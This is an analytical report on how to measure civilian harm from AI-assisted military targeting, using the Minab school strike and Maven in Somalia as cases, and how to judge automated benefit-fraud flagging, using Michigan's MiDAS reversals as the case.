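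- Standard of proof: look for what reviewers had to establish, whom they counted as a civilian, and whether they visited the site or spoke to witnesses. "Not credible" can mean that good evidence contradicted the report, or only that staff could not find a matching strike.
- Missing files: ask for the number of allegations rejected, still open, classified or never assessed, as well as the number upheld. If the army gives only the last of these, its total is at best a lower limit on the strikes that harmed civilians.

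## Counting civilian deaths that official records miss

Independent recorders start from the accounts of people near a strike, so they can find deaths that an army never matched to its own log. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, gathers local news, social media posts, photographs, videos and military statements. Its researchers link sources that describe the same event, look for victims' names, work out where it happened and check which forces were active there.

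After a strike near Jilib, Somalia, in February 2020, US Africa Command announced that it had killed one terrorist and, as far as it knew, no civilians. A Somali journalist then wrote on Twitter that the strike had killed his brother-in-law's daughter and injured three other relatives. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, a local radio station also reported three injuries and named the dead girl as Nurto Kusow, 17.

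Airwars grades each incident by the quality of its sources. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives these totals for American actions since 2007:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | A force accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report the harm and a force was probably active nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | Only one source reports it | 25 | 89–98 |
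| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

Airwars' main estimate of 91 to 167 deaths uses only the top row, which contains about two-fifths of the alleged deaths. US forces had confirmed five deaths by December 2025. That count may not include the teenage boy they belatedly acknowledged killing near El Burr.

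The grades depend on the sources being independent. If the radio station took its facts from the journalist, the Jilib case has only one source. Recorders also hear only about deaths that someone witnessed and dared to describe, so they may never learn of a strike on a village without internet access. Reports can also be false, because an armed group that controls the local media can invent or inflate them.

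Reports of civilian deaths can also take months to emerge. In June 2026 a Guardian investigation found that a US strike on the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations* (2026). The US military acknowledged strikes in the area but no civilian casualties.

Casualty recorders often struggle to establish who carried out a strike. In 2024, Airwars added a category for unknown international forces in Somalia, partly because Turkey had become active there. The group Human Rights Activists in Iran recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths from American and Israeli strikes between 28 February and 23 March 2026, according to CIVIC's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026). That total combines both countries' strikes, so it can't be compared directly with US Central Command's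 single investigation.

It can be even harder to tell whether a dead man was a fighter. Donald Bolduc, a former commander of US special forces in Africa, told The Intercept that the military treated men of fighting age as legitimate targets if it saw them with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab in places it considered supportive of the group. Relatives, by contrast, may have a motive to describe a fighter as a civilian. After the 2014 Gaza war, Israel's military seems to have counted people as civilians unless it had evidence otherwise, according to Lawfare. If the status of many of the dead is unknown, the civilian total depends heavily on whether the recorder counts them as civilians or fighters by default.

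### The dispute over Raqqa

The US-led coalition drove ISIS out of the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars concluded that coalition strikes had killed at least 1,600 civilians there. Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city, visited more than 200 strike sites and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Volunteers compared satellite images to work out when each of 11,000 buildings was hit. According to Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019), local sources had alleged more than 3,000 deaths, of which the researchers accepted about half. They had names for more than 1,000 victims, and Amnesty had verified 641 of them on the ground.

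The coalition had admitted 159 deaths, a tenth of the independent total. But when Amnesty and Airwars published their count, a coalition spokesman told Allinson (2019), in *Amnesty*, that it had recorded 318 credible deaths. According to *Civilian Casualties*, by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, a later review by RAND, a US research institute, used an official figure of 178 and reported that outside groups had identified 744 victims. The independent count is therefore 2.3 to 10 times the official one, depending on the figures compared.

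Some of the gap may reflect uncertainty about who killed whom. Airwars reported that the Syrian Network for Human Rights counted 1,854 civilian deaths in the battle and attributed 1,058 to the coalition, 311 to ISIS and 191 to the coalition's Syrian allies. If those attributions are right, the coalition killed between 1,058 and 1,352 of these people, depending on how many of the remaining 294 deaths it caused. Even the lower number is several times the coalition's own figure.

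Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, objected that outside groups often relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not assess cases in as much detail as the military. His *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com* (2017) reported that the coalition had examined 270 allegations from Airwars and judged 258 not credible. Staff found no coalition strike near 119 of those 258, and 60 were too vague to check. The remaining 79 lacked evidence or were still under assessment.

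Townsend's figures show that many allegations are hard to substantiate, but an allegation without enough evidence may be true. If staff were right about the 119 and the 12 they did not reject, the share of allegations that were true could be anywhere from 4% to 56%. Townsend also argued that such claims helped ISIS, which has no bearing on whether they were true.

Airwars and Amnesty replied that the coalition had neither visited sites nor interviewed survivors. The coalition had dismissed a report about a five-storey building hit on 25 September 2017, where the two groups found that at least 32 civilians had died in and around the basement. Airwars also complained that coalition staff often ignored the coordinates and other details they had requested from it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022). The coalition had asked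 Amnesty for more information about 43 allegations before deciding whether it could investigate them.

### Estimating deaths that appear on no list

Even a careful recorder misses some deaths. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates how many from the overlap between lists. Suppose hospital staff list 60 people killed in a battle, volunteers list 50, and 30 names are on both lists. The hospital has 60% of the volunteers' names. If it also has 60% of everyone who died, there were 100 deaths:

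estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the lists contain 80 different people, so about 20 are on neither.

The lists must cover the same place and period, and the evaluator must match names correctly. If the evaluator misses five matches because of different spellings, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. Being on one list must also not change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose 100 people died, but families who go to the hospital are also more likely to talk to the volunteers, so the lists share 40 names. The estimate falls to 75, and the evaluator concludes that only five people are on neither list instead of 30. If the lists cover mostly different districts and share only 20 names, the estimate rises to 150.

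Two lists can be dependent even when neither influences the other. Suppose 50 people die in a city, where each list catches 80% of deaths, and 50 in the countryside, where each catches 20%. Each list has 50 names and they share 34, so the estimate is 74 deaths instead of 100. Separate estimates for the city and the countryside correctly give 50 each.

A third list can reveal dependence that the evaluator can't explain. In the example of 100 deaths where lists A and B share 40 names, the evaluator could add list C, perhaps from a cemetery, which includes half the people in every group.

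| | On list C | Not on list C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 20 | 20 |
| On A only | 10 | 10 |
| On B only | 5 | 5 |
| On neither A nor B | 15 | Unknown |

List C includes 15 people whom both A and B missed. Among people on C, the odds ratio between A and B is (20 × 15) / (10 × 5) = 6, whereas it would be 1 if A and B were independent. If the ratio is also 6 among people not on C, then all three lists missed 6 × 10 × 5 / 20 = 15 people, which brings the total to 100. Researchers cannot check this assumption from the data, so they usually compare several models of how the lists depend on each other.

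### The death toll in Gaza

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists of deaths: hospital records from Gaza's health ministry, the ministry's online survey, and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models of the overlap between the lists, allowed for characteristics that affect a person's chance of being listed, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 (95% interval 55,298 to 78,525). The ministry's count was 41% below this estimate.

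Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so they may share gaps. The intervals from plausible alternative models together ranged from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, told the NZ Herald that the study was good evidence of an undercount but that its estimate was much less certain than the paper suggested.

Spagat also led a household survey that did not rely on the ministry's lists, reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). Interviewers visited 2,000 households around New Year 2025 and asked what had happened to everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023. From 393 violent deaths among 9,729 people, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths across Gaza by 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure of about 49,090 was 35% lower.

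The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed displaced people from those areas. They could not learn about households in which everyone had died, and the researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. These problems probably make the estimate too low. But one team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its data would reduce the estimate to 64,100. The researchers found no sign that the team had worked badly and attributed the high number to the places it visited.

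A smaller survey by the medical charity MSF (2025) covered its own staff and their families, who are not representative of Gaza's population. Most of the violent deaths they reported were on the ministry's list, and none of the non-violent deaths were. This is some evidence against the claim that the list includes natural deaths.

In January 2026, Israeli media reported that Israel's military accepted a Gaza death toll of around 70,000, according to Reuters (2026). A military spokesman said the reports "do not reflect official data" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). The Gaza health ministry's count was then 71,667, and it does not separate fighters from civilians.

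### The Israeli database of named fighters

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 people believed to belong to the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If that count included all 8,900 and everyone else in it was a civilian, 83% of the dead were civilians. Counting only the 7,330 certain deaths as fighters raises the share to 86%.

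+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* acknowledges that the database omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name. Mohr (2025), in *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, raises the same objection and adds that the database leaves out other armed groups, wartime recruits and the groups' political wings. Whether members of the political wings count as civilians is disputed, but the other omissions could mean that the true civilian share was below 83%.

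The army did not dispute the figures when +972 and Local Call first asked about them. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked, it called them incorrect. Its own public claims were much higher, including 20,000 fighters killed by January 2025. An official security source told the journalists that the army's earlier totals came largely from commanders' estimates. In one case investigated by the newspaper Haaretz, only 10 of 200 people the army had announced as dead terrorists could be verified as Hamas operatives.

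The civilian share depends on both the number of fighters killed and the total number of deaths. For the right-hand column, the ministry's count is assumed to have been as incomplete in May 2025 as the household survey found it to be in January.

| Fighters killed | Civilian share of 53,000 deaths | Civilian share of 81,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 8,900, from the database | 83% | 89% |
| 20,000, from the army's public claim | 62% | 75% |

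The survey can also be used to estimate the minimum share of civilians among the dead without a list of fighters. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56% of violent deaths. If nearly all fighters were men aged 18 to 64, at least about 56% of the dead were civilians, even if every man of that age who was killed was a fighter. For Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's 2024 claim of one civilian killed per fighter to be true, several thousand of the dead fighters would have to have been women, under 18 or over 64.

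### Why a civilian share is not an error rate

A civilian share of deaths of 83% does not mean that 83% of targets were wrong. An army can correctly identify a fighter and kill him along with five relatives in the same house, so five of the six people killed are civilians. It can also mistake a civilian man for a fighter and kill only him.

Suppose every strike kills the person it was aimed at. If m is the share of those people who were civilians, and b is the average number of civilian bystanders killed per strike:

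civilian share = (m + b) / (1 + b)

| Bystanders killed per strike | Share of targets wrongly identified, if 83% of the dead are civilians |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 4.9 | 0% |

So the same civilian share could come from a targeting process that is nearly always wrong or from one that is never wrong. The army reportedly allowed strikes on senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians, but that doesn't show how many civilians the average strike killed. The formula also doesn't account for people killed by shelling and ground troops whom no targeting system suggested, or for strikes that miss the person they were aimed at.

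To calculate the error rate, an evaluator would need the army's record of each strike, showing the time and place, the intended target, the evidence against that target, and whether software had suggested it. The evaluator would also need to know who died and whether the intended target was among them. Independent recorders can often supply the names of the dead, and the evaluator could match their files to the army's records by time and coordinates.

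If an evaluator investigated 200 randomly chosen strikes on people the software had suggested and found that 30 of those people were civilians, the misidentification rate would be 15%, with an interval of about 10% to 20%. The share of bystanders among the dead would not affect this estimate.

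## Finding out whether the AI caused a wrongful strike

An AI caused a wrongful strike only if the strike would not have happened without it. If 30 of 200 people the software suggested as targets turn out to have been civilians, the software may not have caused all 30 mistakes, because analysts working without it might have picked some of the same people from the same faulty records. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the software, so an evaluator has to reconstruct it.

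### From a stored record to a missile

A strike planned with AI usually passes through four stages, and an error at any of them can survive the rest.

| Stage | How a wrongful strike can start there | What to ask about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stored intelligence | A database lists a building as military years after it became civilian | Would the record have been just as wrong without the AI? |
| AI ranking | The software picks the wrong place or ranks an outdated entry highly | Would staff have chosen this target from the same records? |
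| Human approval | Staff approve the target without checking it | Would they have checked more carefully without the software? |
| Weapon | The missile misses, or hits the coordinates of the wrong building | Did AI supply the coordinates or guide the missile? |

The evaluator also has to specify what "without the AI" means. The former head of the agency that runs Maven has said that a 20-person team using the system outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Without Maven, an army might employ 2,000 people and strike the same targets, or keep the 20 and strike far fewer. A building wrongly listed as a target might be hit in the first case but not the second.

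A wrongful strike can have more than one cause. If either an up-to-date record or a careful check would have prevented it, then the outdated record and the lack of a careful check both caused it. An army therefore can't rule out its software as a cause just by showing that the data were wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 deaths, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor put the toll at 156.

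The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Reuters found that the school had had an online presence for years, including photographs of its pupils, and that recent satellite images showed playground markings.

The stored intelligence was apparently wrong before any AI used it. Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, people briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times. In March investigators still did not fully understand how those data had reached the command, according to the newspaper's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). An analyst had reportedly made a note about the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Connecting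 the two might have prevented the strike, whether or not AI was used.

At the ranking stage, Maven recommended the site, according to a September Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, also lists outdated data and satellite images among the causes. Even if Maven did recommend the site, that doesn't show that the strike wouldn't have happened without it. US forces hit at least six other buildings in the adjacent compound, so planners working by hand from the same database could well have chosen the school too.

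Reports about the approval stage suggest two explanations. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff ignored them for "expediency". In this account, as in the early reports about outdated data, people are mainly at fault. Bloomberg put more weight on over-reliance on AI. Staff reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to catch stale data, while Palantir, which supplies it, has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

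Both accounts could be true. If staff ignored the alerts because they were in a hurry, removing Maven might have changed nothing. If they did so because they thought Maven had already checked the data, then without Maven they might have looked more carefully and noticed the playground. In that case, Maven would have helped cause the strike even if it had processed its data correctly. Palantir's statement may matter for legal liability, but it doesn't show whether Maven helped cause the strike.

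Weapons specialists identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The missile seems to have worked, since the reports describe a mistake in choosing the target rather than in hitting it.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but a person can approve a target they would never have considered without the software. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection staff before the war, so AI was not the only recent change.

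### What is on the record about Minab

Unnamed people are the source of several important claims, including the preliminary finding that the United States was at fault, the use of outdated data and the ignored alerts. Even the Washington Post report that US forces were using Maven in the campaign, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), relied on five unnamed people.

The evidence for American responsibility is stronger than the evidence about AI's role. It includes the Tomahawk fragments, a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base, and Admiral Cooper's testimony that the incident matched a US strike. President Trump has denied US responsibility and said that Iran was probably responsible, but neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

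The military opened a formal investigation in March after the preliminary assessment (Michigan Public, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that the language model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to an unnamed official in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The official said the command then needed more time because the failures went back years. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearly finished. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

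On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October, and no release is known since the elections on 3 November. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders can say that the target was wrong and that old data probably contributed, but not whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

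### Somalia before and after Maven

Even a full account of Minab could not show whether AI makes wrongful strikes more common, because that requires comparing many strikes made with and without it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, attempted such a comparison for Somalia, using Airwars' records. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article, says that Maven's computer vision, which picks out objects in images and video, arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

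Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the article's figures for the two years on each side of that date. Dividing deaths by strikes gives the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

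Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

Chance could explain the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. If the share went from 9 of 64 to 32 of 153, it rose by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 18.

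The larger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation reported that US forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, not only members who threatened the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. An insider quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* described "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes".

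These changes preceded Maven by about nine months. The "before" period includes about 15 months under the stricter rules and nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser rules. Even without Maven, the comparison would probably have shown more harm in the second period. Shabibi acknowledges the rule change and adds that lower-ranking commanders gained authority to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

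The number of strikes was also rising before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's count. Most of that year had passed by December 2017. The War Horse, citing Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in Somalia in 2016. If its count uses the same definition as Shabibi's, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes happened outside 2016, most of them in 2017.

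The organisation recording the strikes also changed about halfway through the "after" period. The Bureau gathered most of the Somalia data from before 2019, and Airwars collected later reports. Outside investigators also took more interest in recent strikes. For *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), Amnesty International investigated strikes from October 2017 onwards, including one on 6 December 2017. An evaluator would need to know the exact day Maven came into use to put that strike in the right period.

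Better reporting alone could produce the observed pattern. Suppose one strike in four harmed civilians in both periods, but recorders learned of 56% of the harmful strikes before Maven and 84% afterwards. The recorded share of strikes that harmed civilians would rise from 14% to 21%, although the true share stayed at 25%.

The comparison also can't separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because that information is classified. If Maven had assisted only 30 of the 153 later strikes and raised the risk of civilian harm in those by 10 percentage points, the share of all 153 that harmed civilians would have risen by only about two points.

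A better comparison could use Airwars' incident records from March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven had not arrived, and from the two years afterwards. This would remove much of the effect of the rule change, but the first period has few strikes. If it had 40, and about a fifth of strikes harmed civilians in both periods, the estimated difference between their rates would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Iraq and Syria can't serve as a control group, because Maven reportedly arrived there in the same month.

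### No evidence of less harm

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures from Somalia fit that conclusion, and it is a fair challenge to people who promote AI as a way to protect civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the figures do not support that claim.

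But they don't show that Maven caused more harm either. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 30%, Maven reduced it to 21%. If the rules would have made no difference, Maven may have raised it by seven points. Shabibi writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible", but the headlines, which link the arrival of AI to rising deaths, could easily give readers the impression that AI caused the rise.

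An evaluator should also separate harm per strike from total harm. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes without AI and 15 of them harm civilians. With AI, it finds more targets and makes 200 strikes, of which 20 harm civilians. The risk per strike has fallen from 15% to 10%, but the number of strikes that harm civilians has risen from 15 to 20.

Maven's poor early accuracy doesn't settle whether it caused a wrongful strike. According to Manson's book, the first models' accuracy sometimes fell below 10% in unfamiliar terrain. But Somalia was familiar terrain, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Also, if analysts knew the output was poor and ignored it, Maven may have had little effect, good or bad.

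### A vehicle at Barisha

The AI's role is easier to trace in a case from Syria. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. According to Manson's book, as reported by Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home.

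If the observers would not have noticed the vehicle in time, the attack would not have happened without Maven. Yet Maven's output may have been correct, since it detected a vehicle that was there. If the men were civilians, the error was in treating the vehicle as a threat, and a test of Maven's detections would have counted this one as a success. To find out whether Maven endangered civilians, an evaluator would also have to examine what commanders did with correct detections.

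The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

### Logs and saved outputs

An investigator first has to establish whether anyone used AI in a strike, and the military can't always say. In February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

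When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of its use, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. Finding no indication of AI use is weak evidence that it wasn't used if the records cannot show whether it was. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target.

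A useful log would record, with the time of each event:

- the database entry as it stood then, its source and when someone last verified it
- who first proposed the target, and whether that was before or after the software ranked it
- the model version, its inputs, and the score or recommendation it produced
- what appeared on each person's screen, which alerts they dismissed and how long they spent on the case
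- who approved the target, and the coordinates they sent to the weapon

The order of events can rule out some explanations. If planners added the Minab building to a target list in 2015, Maven did not add it, because the project did not yet exist. Maven might still have moved it up the list or led staff to skip a check. If the log showed that an officer dismissed an alert before opening Maven, it would be harder to argue that the officer relied on Maven's recommendation.

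The army also needs to save the model and its outputs. Developers update both software and data, so rerunning today's model on today's corrected database would not reproduce the recommendation that staff saw in February. The agency that runs Maven already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI. If that disclosure stayed with the target file until the strike, Central Command could easily answer questions like the one about al-Rawi.

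### Replaying the decision

A log can show what happened, but not what staff would have done without the AI. An army can estimate that by giving the saved file to new crews, with the AI's output for some and without it for others. Suppose it randomly divides 40 crews into four groups of ten and tests them on a building that became a school years ago.

| | Crews shown the old record | Crews shown the corrected record |
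|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 9 of 10 approve the strike | 1 of 10 |
| Without the AI | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Correcting the record prevents almost all the wrongful approvals. With the old record, using the AI raises them from four to nine, so both the record and the AI matter. But each group had only ten crews, so chance could explain some of that increase, and the army should test more crews.

Even if those rates were exact, they would give only a range for the probability that the AI caused a crew to approve a particular strike. Out of ten crews, nine would approve with the AI and four without it. Only one crew would reject the strike with the AI, so at least three of the four that would approve without it are among the nine. The AI therefore made the difference for five or six of the nine, or 56% to 67%. If the original crew was like the ones tested, the probability that it approved the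 strike because of the AI is within that range.

The replay needs to resemble the original decision. Crews would recognise Minab, so the evaluator should change the place names and place the file among files on ordinary targets. Crews also need the same time limit and workload as the original crew, because haste may have contributed to the strike. If the system includes a language model, the evaluator should run it many times.

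### Introducing the software in stages

An evaluator can measure the AI's effect on real operations by staggering its introduction. Suppose an army has 12 similar units and gives the software to three of them each quarter, in random order. Each month, the evaluator compares the units that have it with those still waiting. If a new president loosens the strike rules, the change affects both groups, so the evaluator is much less likely to mistake it for an effect of the AI.

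The evaluator should count the strikes each unit makes and thoroughly check a random sample of them. Relying on complaints would repeat the reporting problem from Somalia. Units that have the software should also avoid passing its targets to units that don't, or the comparison will understate the software's effect. With 12 units and few wrongful strikes, the result may be imprecise, so the army might need to run the comparison for a long time.

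Commanders may object to withholding a useful tool from troops in danger. The objection is strongest when the army could equip everyone at once. If it has to train units in turn anyway, choosing the order at random does little harm, although a unit in heavy fighting might reasonably go first and be left out of the comparison.

Maven is already available to every US service and combatant command, so the Pentagon can no longer stagger its introduction. It could still stagger the release of new features, such as one that blocks approval of a target until someone rechecks an old record.

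## Judging fraud-flagging systems from appeals, refunds and court rulings

People wrongly accused of benefit fraud can object, unlike people killed in wrongful strikes. Investigators can therefore sometimes learn years later whether a fraud flag was correct, when a tribunal hears an appeal, a government repays money, a court rules on a lawsuit or an agency has to review its old decisions. But each of these sources covers only some of the people accused, who may differ from the rest.

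Suppose an agency makes 10,000 fraud decisions based on its software's flags. A thousand people appeal and 700 of them win, a reversal rate of 70%. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,000 decisions, so the error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 7%, if those 9,000 were all correct, to 97%, if they were all wrong.

If people who let a decision stand are no more likely to have been wrongly accused than people who appeal, the upper limit falls to 70%. But that assumption makes sense only for people who knew about the decision. If 4,000 of the agency's letters went to old addresses, the upper limit is 82%, which includes the 700 successful appeals, 70% of the 5,000 people who got the letter and did not appeal, and all 4,000 who never got it.

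People who do get the letter may not appeal because it gives no reasons, because they missed the deadline or can't find a lawyer, or because the sum is too small to be worth the trouble. But a guilty person facing a large penalty has good reason to appeal. Appeals also provide no information about fraud the software missed.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find fraud by comparing unemployment benefit claims with employers' records. According to the complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the software spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first six weeks, lost the job and truthfully claimed benefit for the other seven would appear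 to have earned $400 a week in all 13 weeks.

The agency then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or no reply within ten days, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The complaint alleged that some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, because the software also checked claims from the previous six years. The penalty could be four times the benefit paid.

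*Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2023) shows how little an appeal rate can reveal about errors. The agency sent Lillian Scott six notices on one day in May 2014. One accused her of misleading the agency but did not explain how. She protested in 2018, after the agency had begun taking her tax refunds and part of her wages, and it told her she was too late. In 2023 the court gave her 30 days to apply for a review. Nine years after the accusation, nobody had ruled on whether it was true. Until 2018, any appeal statistics would have counted her as someone who had not challenged the decision.

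A state audit published in February 2016 found that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included cases that judges had dismissed, modified or sent back, so not all were findings of innocence. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit, but it resisted reopening old cases. A spokesman said state law forbade this after a year, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. Congressman Sander Levin replied that the US Department of Labor disagreed, Michigan Public reported.

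In January 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was reviewing the remaining cases (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

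| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had been appealed, only 7% of the total. If judges upheld the findings in 8% of those, an evaluator who knew only the appeal results could have concluded only that between 7% and 99% of all the findings were wrong. The re-review narrows this to about 72%. It also supports the assumption, at least in Michigan, that people who appeal have been wrongly accused more often than people who don't. The agency may have referred stronger cases to investigators, so the lower reversal rate for the cases they saw doesn't prove that they halved the errors.

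### What Michigan's 93% means

The best-known figure for MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from the first part of the review. By January 2017 the state had re-examined 22,427 automated findings and overturned 20,965, according to the Associated Press (2017). If all 22,427 are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed only about 74% of the remaining automated findings. Both the University of Michigan (2024) and Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, set the 93% beside the roughly 40,000 people accused. A reader could easily but wrongly infer that the review found about 37,000 of them innocent.

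The Court of Appeals quotes an earlier ruling that called the overturned findings "false-positives", but the 93% figure is the share of accusations that were wrong, not the false-positive rate. The earlier ruling also credited the review to the state's auditor general, while the agency's statements indicate that its own staff did it. Those staff had some reason to uphold their employer's decisions, which makes such a high reversal rate more convincing.

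The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency sometimes reversed a fraud finding without establishing that the person was innocent. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which the agency published, gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had relied on averaged wages, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency cleared these claimants unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of those cleared may have been working while they claimed.

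In August 2017 the agency said that most of the people it had cleared of fraud had still been overpaid. If so, at most about 35% of the 62,784 findings were wrong about the overpayment, although 70% were wrong about the fraud. The agency gave no count to support its statement, and averaged wages could not have shown who had been overpaid.

Counting refunds would have made the problem look much smaller. By January 2017 the state had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people, about an eighth of the number of findings it had overturned. In many cases it had never collected the penalty, so it had nothing to refund.

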